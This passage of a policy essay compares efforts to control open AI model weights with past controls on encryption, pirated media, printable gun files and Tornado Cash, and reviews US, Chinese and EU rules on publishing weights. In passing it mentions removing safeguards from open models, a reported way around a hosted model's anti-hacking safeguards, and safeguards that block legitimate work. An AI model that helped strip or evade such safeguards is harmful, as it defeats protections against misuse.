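Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) counted 14.3 million web servers with trusted certificates in March 2015. If that total also applied to the FREAK scan, the first row represents about 5 million vulnerable servers. They also found that 14.8 per cent of mail servers using one common form of encryption were vulnerable to Logjam.

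These figures count servers that an attacker could have exploited, not actual attacks, and FREAK also required a vulnerable browser. Adrian argued that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its restrictions before engineers designed the protocol. This is plausible because the protocol offered the weak keys only to satisfy the export rules. The rules therefore left a security hole that lasted 15 years after their main provisions ended and affected Americans whose encryption the government had never meant to weaken.

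### How states adapted

Governments that could no longer stop strong encryption from spreading looked for other ways to read messages. The NSA secretly worked to weaken commercial products and standards. Reporters found evidence that it had put a back door in a random number generator called Dual EC DRBG, which some programs used to create encryption keys. The security company RSA reportedly accepted $10 million from the agency to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly inserting a back door.

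Until about 2014, police could also legally order Apple and Google to bypass the encryption on particular phones. The companies then redesigned their systems so that they could no longer do this. In February 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help unlock the iPhone of a man who had carried out a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. Apple challenged the order, and the FBI paid another company to break into the phone instead.

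The largest police successes came from networks that criminals had chosen for their secrecy. EncroChat, for example, sold modified phones with encrypted messaging. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators got into its system and put software on the phones that copied messages without breaking the encryption used to send them. By June 2023 Europol had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests worldwide.

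The FBI went further with ANOM, a messaging service it secretly ran itself. The FBI, the Australian police and other partners distributed about 12,000 phones through criminal networks. The app sent investigators a readable copy of every message, 27 million in total. Police announced the operation in June 2021, after more than 800 arrests.

Both operations succeeded because many offenders relied on a single supplier. They could not reach someone who used a free messaging app on an ordinary phone. Some offenders probably learned from the publicity to avoid specialist networks.

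### Apple's backups and Europe's message scanning

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to cloud data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts a customer's backups so that even Apple cannot read them. After the order leaked in February, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain rather than build a way around it. In August the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order, limited to British users.

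The order could influence the default for millions of people because one company supplied the service, but it could not stop a British user from encrypting files with a free program before uploading them.

The European Commission proposed a law in May 2022 under which authorities could order messaging services to search for child abuse material, even in end-to-end encrypted messages. The service would have to check messages on the user's device before encrypting them. In November 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that exempted end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position in November 2025 but supported letting companies scan voluntarily. Parliament and the governments then had to negotiate a final text.

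Even a compulsory scanning rule would apply in practice only to services that a regulator could identify and penalise. Someone who compiles their own copy of an open-source messaging program can leave out the scanner, much as someone running a local AI model can delete its filter.

### How well does the comparison with AI hold up?

Writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, JP Schnapper-Casteras compared calls to ban Chinese open models with the earlier campaign against encryption. He argued that Washington had wrongly treated the technology itself as the threat, and that regulators should focus on "conduct, not code". He is also a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI. His comparison is most useful as a warning that controls can burden lawful users, as the encryption export rules clearly did. It is less useful for predicting whether controls on AI would work,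 because AI differs from encryption in ways that affect enforcement.

The first difference is the cost of creating the technology. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP alone, using published mathematics, and volunteers improved it. If the government had stopped him, thousands of other people could still have written something similar. A retired NSA official told him in 2004 that the agency had been particularly worried that others would learn how to do so from PGP's source code. By contrast, only about a dozen companies supply the strong open AI models. A government that persuaded them to stop publishing could slow the supply of new models much more than the export rules slowed the supply of encryption software. But it would need the cooperation of other governments, above all China's.

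Encryption also needs very little computing power. An ordinary computer of 1991 could run PGP, whereas the largest open AI models need specialised servers. Corgea concedes that the comparison "strains" because an AI model, unlike public mathematics, is a service with a real chokepoint, so a government can enforce restrictions more easily. That is true of hosted models and, to a lesser extent, of open models too large to run at home, but not of the image generators that people already run on gaming computers, which are much closer to PGP in this respect.

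The benefits and harms of encryption and AI are harder to compare. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and banking and shopping online depend on it. It can help criminals hide, as Zimmermann acknowledged to the Senate, but it does not carry out their crimes. A capable AI model can find security holes for a company that wants to repair them or for a thief, and it can produce a fake nude by itself. In 2020, the AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned against assuming that disclosing AI research helps defenders more than attackers, as disclosing a software flaw often does. A software company can issue a patch within days, but some harms that AI might cause have no comparable remedy.

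One uncontrolled copy of an encryption program or an AI model can supply everyone, because people can duplicate the file without limit. A well-designed cipher can stay secure for decades, whereas an AI model falls behind newer ones within months. However, a model that can already help someone do serious harm keeps that ability when a better one appears.

The export rules worked partly because the NSA gained from every user who kept the weak browser, even if a few careful users avoided it. Partial control of AI could similarly help against fake nudes. It would help much less against a pandemic virus, because the few people determined enough to make one are also the most likely to seek out an uncontrolled copy of the AI, as PGP's early users did with encryption.

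## What happened when other software and digital files were controlled?

Governments and companies have also tried to control songs, films, gun designs and financial software, and here too the files stayed in circulation. Music and film piracy is the most useful comparison, because sales figures and web traffic show how much enforcement changed what people did.

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers, Biddle, England and colleagues, argued in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* that copy protection could not stop people from sharing digital files without permission. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people do this, including passing discs between friends. They assumed that any widely distributed file will reach some users in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. A protection that only one person in a million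 can break is then of little use, because everyone else can download that person's copy. Freedom to Tinker (2002), a technology policy blog, called this "break once, infringe anywhere".

### Where the argument fits AI models

The developer of an open-weight model releases it as a file that anyone can copy. The safeguards trained into the model have the same weakness as copy protection, because once one person removes them and uploads the altered copy to a model hub, everyone else can download it.

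The weights of a hosted model are closer to a trade secret. Biddle and colleagues excluded military, industrial and personal secrets from their argument because few people hold them. A leak can turn secret weights into a widely distributed file, as happened with Meta's LLaMA, but until then the argument doesn't apply.

Biddle and colleagues also listed what file sharing needs: a source of new files, a network to carry them, a way to search, storage, and devices that can play the files. Almost any computer in 2002 could play a song, and a gaming computer can now run an image generator, so the argument applies almost unchanged to the models people use to make fake nudes. It is weaker for Kimi K3, which would take about a day and a half to download at 100 megabits a second and needs a server that few people own.

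Even for songs, the engineers thought protection could sometimes work. If files reached everyone instantly, the best protection would fail, but if people could share only within small, isolated groups, even weak protection would work well. Most real cases fall in between, so the outcome depends on how quickly and easily people can find a copy.

### From Napster to BitTorrent

By 1998 websites were offering large collections of free music from central servers. Copyright owners threatened the operators with legal action, and the sites soon disappeared from the mainstream. Napster, launched in 1999, left the songs on its users' computers and kept only a central index of which users had which songs. Record companies sued. A court ordered Napster first to block certain searches, such as "Metallica", and then to police its whole network, and users left as the index shrank.

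The file-sharing network Gnutella had no central index. Each computer passed search requests on to others, and anyone could write a program that joined the network. Grokster, a company that gave away a similar program, won in two lower courts partly because it had no control over what its users shared. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against it, holding that a company that distributes a product to promote copyright infringement is liable for its users' resulting infringement. Grokster closed that November. The ruling depended on the company's intentions, so it did not make file-sharing software illegal in itself.

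By then many people were using BitTorrent, which splits a file into pieces and has each downloader pass pieces on to others. Biddle and colleagues had noticed that most Gnutella users took files without offering any, so a few computers supplied most of the material and were easy targets. BitTorrent eased this problem, but its users still needed to find files, which websites such as The Pirate Bay listed.

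Each legal victory therefore removed a central service, and users moved to one with fewer central parts. But *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) describes how film piracy partly shifted back from BitTorrent to "cyberlockers", companies that store users' files on their own servers. One of them, Megaupload, was at one point the thirteenth most visited site on the internet. Many pirates evidently preferred a convenient service to one that would be hard to shut down.

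The fight over DVDs shows that copy protection can fail technically without ruining the business it protects. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, which removed the encryption from DVDs. American courts ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop publishing the program and linking to copies of it, but people kept spreading the code, even printing it on T-shirts. DVDs still sold far better than the industry had expected. As Biddle and colleagues pointed out, only a very determined or price-sensitive person would download a film over the internet connections of the time when renting one cost a few dollars.

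### Closing Megaupload

On 19 January 2012 the US Department of Justice shut down Megaupload and seized its servers. Danaher and Smith measured the effect on digital film sales and rentals by comparing 12 countries where use of Megaupload and its sister site Megavideo had differed. In the month before the shutdown, the two sites had reached nearly 17 per cent of internet users in Spain but less than 2 per cent in the United States. If some of the sites' users switched to legal films, sales should have risen more in Spain than in the United States, after allowing for each country's existing trend.

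Sales rose more in the countries where Megaupload had been popular. The researchers estimated that the shutdown raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the next 18 weeks. They found no similar pattern when they repeated the comparison a year later, which makes a seasonal explanation less likely.

The effect was small in absolute terms. The estimates imply about 53,500 to 66,400 extra purchases and rentals a week, or roughly one for every 400 visitors to the two sites. The sites had about 24 million visitors in those countries in December 2011. The figures leave out DVDs, cinemas and other studios, but most of Megaupload's users did not become regular customers of the studios in the study.

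Cinemas may not have gained from the shutdown. An early version of a study of 1,344 films in 49 countries, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Research*, found that overall box office revenue fell slightly or did not change afterwards, though blockbusters seem to have earned more. One possible reason is that smaller films had benefited from recommendations by people who watched them for free.

### Blocking one site or many

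A government that cannot seize a foreign website's servers can order internet providers to block the site. British courts repeatedly ordered such blocks, and *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of them. The orders covered providers with about 98 per cent of the market, so there was no large group of unaffected customers to use as a comparison. The researchers instead compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them. They had records of 24,620 individual users for the 2014 round, but only averages for ten groups for the earlier rounds.

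| Sites blocked | Visits to those sites | Visits to other piracy sites | Use of paid streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, May 2012 | Fell 80 to 95% | Rose at other BitTorrent sites | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, November 2013 | Fell 80 to 90% | Fell at cyberlockers, but not at BitTorrent sites | Rose 8% |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Fell 88% | Fell | Rose 7 to 12% |

The last column compares what the affected users did with what the researchers estimate they would have done without the block. A rise of 7 to 12 per cent came to about one extra visit to a paid service every four to six months.

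Danaher and colleagues think blocking many sites worked better because it made piracy less convenient. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses 19 may have to find and learn to use an unfamiliar one, which might carry malicious software. Fear of punishment is a less likely explanation, since it should also have reduced visits to BitTorrent sites in 2013. Only visits to cyberlockers fell, probably because the blocked sites had included pages of links to the films stored there.

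The number of blocked sites may not be the whole explanation. Netflix launched in Britain in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, so the people who lost that site had less experience of a legal alternative than those affected by the blocks in 2013 and 2014.

The study also followed users for only three months after each round, and some may have returned to piracy later. The Motion Picture Association of America gave money to the research programme behind both this study and the Megaupload study, and film studios supplied the sales data for the Megaupload study. The researchers say neither the association nor the studios had any control over the findings.

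Other studies found little effect, or effects that faded. Danaher and colleagues summarise several of them:

- When the authorities closed Kino.to, a German site that linked to pirated films, new sites replaced it and legal viewing did not rise.
- A Dutch block of The Pirate Bay produced no lasting fall in piracy.
- A Swedish law that made it easier to take pirates to court raised music sales by 36 per cent for six months, but sales returned to normal when enforcement slackened.
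- Laws that warned and then punished repeat offenders did not increase cinema revenue in six countries, although digital music sales rose by about 25 per cent under the French version.

Each further round of blocking may also achieve less. Smith, Danaher and Telang suggest in *Website Blocking Revisited* that the remaining pirates may be more scattered or less willing to pay.

### Making the legal version easier

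Biddle and colleagues advised companies to compete with piracy on "convenience and low cost". They warned that stronger protection could reduce sales, because a song with copying restrictions is less useful than the pirated version.

The American television network NBC withdrew its programmes from Apple's iTunes store in December 2007. Danaher and three other researchers found in 2010 that piracy of those programmes rose by about 11 per cent after the withdrawal. Piracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount when the programmes returned in September 2008. Some viewers may have got used to pirating. The study is good evidence that losing a convenient legal source increases piracy, but weaker evidence that restoring one reverses the increase. It also cannot show how much of any later decline in piracy streaming caused.

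Hosted AI models are convenient for most lawful users, who don't want to set up a server. But safeguards that block legitimate work can drive these users to alternatives, just as restrictions on purchased songs can. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, switched to open-weight models when safeguards blocked their work.

A film pirate can switch to paying for the film, but no lawful service can offer a fake nude of a colleague to someone who wants one. Convenient legal services can therefore do little to stop him, and the figures for legal streaming can't be used to predict how many people would stop making abusive images.

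### Printable guns

In 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The pistol fires one shot and has no serial number. The State Department cited the arms export rules that had once covered encryption and told the company to remove the files. By then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites.

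The federal government settled with Defense Distributed in 2018, but several states opposed publication of the company's 3D-printed gun files. New Jersey's attorney general threatened the company with legal action that July, according to Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey's crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* (2026). The state then made it a crime to give such files to anyone who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains. Defense Distributed argued that the law violated its freedom of speech.

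A federal appeals court ruled for New Jersey in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the case raised new questions about constitutional protection for computer code. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the court found that code can be protected speech, but that Defense Distributed had not presented enough facts to show that its own code was "expressive".

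In an August petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something is protected automatically or only with further signs of expression. The justices had not yet agreed to hear the case when Josh C (2026) reported on the petition in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

The New Jersey law can deter an identifiable company from openly supplying the files, but it is much less able to deter an anonymous person from sharing an existing copy.

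### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash pools cryptocurrency from many people so that outsiders can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. It runs on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. Its developers permanently gave up control of the contracts that pool the funds, so they could not switch them off even if ordered to.

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions that barred Americans from using Tornado Cash, which it accused of laundering more than $7 billion since 2019. The software host GitHub took down the project's code for a time, but the contracts kept running. The Record's *Tornado Cash* noted evidence that North Korean hackers were still using the service. The sanctions gave lawful users who wanted privacy a strong reason to stop, but gave less reason to hackers who were already breaking the law.

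American courts disagreed about whether the sanctions were legal. A Florida court upheld them in 2023, but in November 2024 an appeals court ruled against the Treasury in a separate case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Judge Willett (2024) held that the unchangeable contracts were not "property", which is what the law allows the government to block. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains that nobody could control the contracts or exclude others from using them, and that the ruling may not protect services whose operators keep some control. According to Blockworks' *Appeals court rules against OFAC, says Tornado Cash sanctions unlawful*, Willett acknowledged that this left the government unable to block some harmful technology, but said it was for Congress to change the law.

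The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The following month, a Texas judge ruled that they had been unlawful and permanently barred the department from enforcing them. CryptoSlate reported in *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal* that another appeals court later set aside the Florida ruling.

Prosecutors could still pursue the developers. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions, and prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on both, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* (2026). Storm asked the judge to acquit him on all counts, but she did not rule at a hearing in April 2026. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman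 Storm should be acquitted* (2026) reported his lawyers' argument that a conviction would make it a crime to publish decentralised software. Prosecutors replied that he had helped money launderers and profited from them.

### Who changed their behaviour?

None of these efforts eliminated the file or program they targeted. Enforcement changed behaviour most when it reached an intermediary that many people depended on and the next option was noticeably worse. The British blocks are the clearest example. Blocking The Pirate Bay stopped most visits to it, but so many people moved to other sites that paid viewing did not increase lastingly. People were less likely to move when the courts blocked many sites together. By the same reasoning, removing an AI model from one hub should achieve little if several equally convenient hubs still offer it.

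The evidence that ordinary users change more than determined ones is uneven. In the 2014 British data, the 122 people who had used the blocked sites most also cut their visits to other piracy sites, from 179 a month to 62. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because the researchers grouped people by their use of the blocked sites in the preceding three months, and unusually heavy use often subsides. The heaviest users may also have been people who found piracy easy rather than people determined to pirate. Determined users could get round the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. After the 2012 and 2013 blocks, visits to sites offering such networks rose among the heaviest users of the blocked sites, but only to about one or two a month.

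Film studios can count it as a success if a few per cent more people pay, even though millions of others still pirate films. Reducing misuse without stopping it is more useful against fake nudes than against an attack on a hospital's network.

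## Can governments stop weights from being published or exported?

Governments tried to control songs, gun files and Tornado Cash when they were already circulating. They could act earlier with AI models, because only about a dozen companies supply strong open models. If a rule stopped a company from uploading its weights, there would be no public copies to track down. The United States, China and the European Union have all written rules that bear on the decision to publish, but by late 2026 none had a general ban on publishing weights.

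### The American exemption for published information

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as restrictions on the movement of goods, money and information across borders. The Commerce Department runs the main American controls on civilian technology, and its regulations treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But they do not apply to published software or technology, meaning anything that anyone may obtain and pass on. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. A company may therefore need a licence to send secret weights to one laboratory abroad, but not to post the same file on Hugging Face, where every laboratory abroad can download it.

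The department could narrow this exemption, as it has for some gun files. A file that is ready to load into a 3D printer to make a firearm stays under export control even after somebody posts it online. The department has not narrowed the exemption for model weights.

In January 2025 the Biden administration put weights on the control list for the first time, under the code ECCN 4E091. Exporters would have needed a licence for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted open weights. The Commerce Department said the economic and social benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

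The exemption followed a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government leave publication unrestricted, monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Closed models still lead, but the danger of an open model depends on its own capabilities. GLM-5.3, an open model, can turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, which no open model could do in 2024.

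An essay on Just Security, a law and policy website, argued against export controls on open models because public information would get past partial limits. It proposed instead assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable release method. Someone would still need the power to stop a developer who chose an unsuitable one.

### The order that switched off Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against a hosted model. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected users. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and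 civil penalties without explaining why the restriction was necessary.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and also applied to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, as Khawam explains, so it switched off both models for everyone that night, including Americans.

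Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It objected that such a narrow weakness should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government's letter to the company contained no details that could be used to check the claim.

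On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that defend critical infrastructure. It withdrew the whole licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access to Fable 5 began to return the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

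The legal basis was doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, noted that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also noted that the order departed from the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

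Even so, one letter to one company ended access worldwide within hours. A government with power over the host can therefore block everyone it wants to exclude from a hosted model, at least for a time, though in this case every lawful user lost access too.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights in the spring, the same letter could have made the company close its own service and delete its download page, and American model hubs would probably have removed their copies. But every copy people had already downloaded would have kept working, with the same weakness. The department would also have had to explain how export law applied to a file that was already public.

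A letter sent before publication might be more effective. The weights are secret until the upload, so the department could argue that the upload itself exports them. The developer could answer that the regulations don't require anyone to ask permission before publishing. No court has settled which argument is right.

### China's draft controls

China has more influence over open models than any other country, because its companies have published most of the strong ones. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies subject to export controls. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence. One of the proposed bans covers AI that generates malicious code for attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

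For large models in general, the draft proposes a licence. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that it would cover the weights, source code, architecture and some training methods of any model that meets at least one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on overall performance, a specialised skill, number of requests, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure.

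The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* suggested that the size test would apply only to models trained on data important to national security. ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both read the three tests as alternatives that apply regardless of the training data. The draft has separate entries for models trained on sensitive data.

The calculation test would catch nothing yet. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above the line on 20 October, and put the largest at about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the way there. Chinese developers have fewer chips than American ones, and their mixture-of-experts designs keep the count low. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each weight used on each token:

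calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, so by this formula its training would reach 10²⁶ calculations only after about 160 trillion tokens, several times what developers usually report. If it used all its weights for each token, about 6 trillion tokens would be enough.

The size test therefore matters more at present. It would cover Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models that ChinaTalk names, but a developer could avoid it by keeping a model just under two trillion weights. The top-ten test is harder to avoid, but it is also harder to apply because the draft does not name a ranking body and rankings often disagree. A fairly weak model could also qualify just because many people use it.

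The draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, even when the model behind them meets a test. Lutnick's letter required a licence for that kind of access. The Chinese approach fits the usual meaning of export better, since with such access the weights stay on the company's servers. Under the draft, putting a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though companies could get an automatic licence for overseas servers they own. According to the ministry's answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), lightweight versions that run on a user's device are also exempt.

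China's proposed export controls would exempt technology that is already public, through an open release or an academic paper. For new open releases, the ministry promised automatic licences, which would let a company go ahead as soon as it registered, Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reported. ChinaTalk pointed out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

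The draft would therefore not stop open releases, but it would give the government a way to stop them. Officials would learn of each release in advance, when they issued its automatic licence, and could later decide that some kinds of model need a real review.

### Does publishing count as exporting?

One part of the Chinese announcement, a registration requirement, took effect at once. From 16 October until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any listed technology, and must also register exports already under way. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases.

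The announcement does not clearly say whether uploading weights is an export. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of what companies must register. Open weights come with a licence that lets people everywhere use them, so on this reading most open releases would probably have to be registered. But the American law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), calls the range of activities that companies must register "unsettled". A developer could argue that a public upload has no foreign buyer and no contract. However, the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. The promise of automatic licences also implies that publishing is an export, because an activity outside the rules would not need a licence.

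Companies went ahead before the lawyers agreed. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. The announcement came within a week of the draft, so registration evidently did not delay them for long.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson still described the catalogue changes as a draft, but reported that companies had become more careful. Alibaba had announced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, much as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The timing suggests that the draft influenced them, but they had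 other reasons too. Alibaba had kept some of its largest models closed in earlier years, and Tencent's chief AI scientist said that models would soon be capable enough to do real harm. In October, the security company CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

### The European exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act does not require permission to publish a model. It sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the companies are based. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act excuses open models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, along with information about the model's design and use, under a licence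 that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret this strictly and exclude licences that impose extra terms on large commercial users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably fail for this reason.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. By ChinaTalk's figures, the largest Chinese models are above this threshold but below the Chinese one. Kimi K2.5 is below both, though it scored about as well as GPT-5. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and would need to do so to cover efficient models like Kimi K2.5.

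Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine one that refuses. But a recall cannot retrieve copies that have already been downloaded. The Act's preamble says early notification is particularly important for models that a developer plans to release openly, because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

It is unclear how the developer of a powerful open model can meet the duty to reduce serious risks when users can remove its safeguards in minutes. Filtering the training data might satisfy the Commission for some biological risks. If regulators decided that a developer could meet the duty for a particular model only by keeping its weights private, the duty would effectively ban publishing them in Europe.

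| Rule | Use through a host | Weights already public | New open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US export rules | Not an export, in the department's earlier opinions | Exempt | No licence |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 (withdrawn) | Licence for every foreign user | Not tested | Not tested |
| China's draft | Exempt | Exempt | Automatic licence |
| EU AI Act | Allowed, with duties for the developer | Allowed, with duties for the developer | Allowed, with fewer duties unless the model has systemic risk |

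### Are model weights speech?

An American law against publishing weights would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to laws that require a licence before publication. But *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech at all.

The argument that weights are speech starts from the Supreme Court's view, in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), that creating and spreading information is speech. Weights are information, and developers publish them partly so that other researchers can study and build on their work. The *Bernstein* ruling on encryption had already rejected the idea that code loses protection because a computer can run it. A ban might also depend on what a model can tell people. If the government suppressed a model because it explains how to grow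 a virus, the government would be restricting information because of its content, which courts rarely allow.

The opposing argument is that weights do not express anyone's ideas. Programmers write source code that other programmers can read, but an automatic process sets the weights, and even their developer can't read an argument or a method from trillions of numbers. On this view, a file of weights is more like a machine part than an essay, and the user speaks when he publishes what the model wrote. The Third Circuit's gun-file ruling of February 2026 helps this side because the court wanted evidence that the code was expressive.

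A court could also treat weights as partly speech and partly a tool. A federal appeals court did this in 2001 with DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs. It accepted that code is speech but upheld the ban on posting the program because the ban targeted what the program did. Under this approach, the government has to show that a restriction serves an important purpose and does not burden much more speech than necessary. This seems to suit a model that can break into computer networks by itself better than one that is dangerous mainly because of what it says.

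Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film censorship systems to provide quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, and to place the burden of proof on the government. Lutnick's letter included no comparable protections. It took effect immediately, gave no reasons and had no end date.

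### One country or several

If the United States alone stopped its companies from publishing weights, the best downloadable model would still be available, because it is Chinese. Another essay on Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would probably not slow China, but would push governments, universities and new companies around the world towards Chinese ones. Many of these users can't afford to train their own model or depend on an expensive hosted one.

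If China alone stopped publication, the best new open model would be American, and by Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026 the lag would grow from 93 days to 177, a real but not a long delay. Other countries would also be affected. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

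A joint restriction by the United States, China and the few other countries with capable developers, such as France, would nearly stop the supply of leading open models. People would keep improving existing models through fine-tuning and better tools, but they would have no new large model to start from.

Such an agreement would be easier to check than a limit on secret training, because a public release is visible to everyone. But a government could let a model leak and deny responsibility. Thieves would also have more reason to steal weights that nobody could download, so developers would need better security than Meta had when LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023.

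If training keeps getting cheaper, companies in more countries will be able to build models as capable as today's. Each of those countries would also have to join the agreement for the restriction to last. A country that stayed out could win over the developers who had relied on Chinese and American open models.

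## What can still be controlled after publication?

An agreement among a few governments could nearly stop the supply of new open models, but existing ones would stay in circulation. Governments still have some power over these models, because many of their users depend on a company that a regulator can find.

### Hosts and business users

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and business at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that a state could keep companies from hosting or using a model even while individuals went on downloading it. Companies are much easier to find and punish than a student running a model on a laptop. A bank that uses a banned model to answer its customers has auditors, contracts and employees who might report it, and a fine could cost more than the model saves. But the ban would also limit individuals' access to the largest models, which most of them reach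 through hosting companies.

Such a ban would affect much ordinary use. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of the text sent through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hosted models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Their share of the whole market is probably lower, since many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Atlantic Council reports that nearly half the founders who answered a survey by Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, used open-weight models in their products.

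A hosting ban would affect much less misuse than lawful use. A man who wants a fake nude of a colleague doesn't need a host. A criminal who wants Kimi K3 to help attack a hospital probably does, but he can choose one in another country, or rent bare servers and load the model himself. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that scaring the big cloud companies away from Chinese models would "just drive startups to sketchier providers" (The Decoder, *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*). Criminals could use those providers too. Careful hosts barred from offering K3 would also be unable to log, ban and report people who misuse it, so a ban could sharply cut lawful use and still weaken control over crime.

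### What Washington has done about Chinese models

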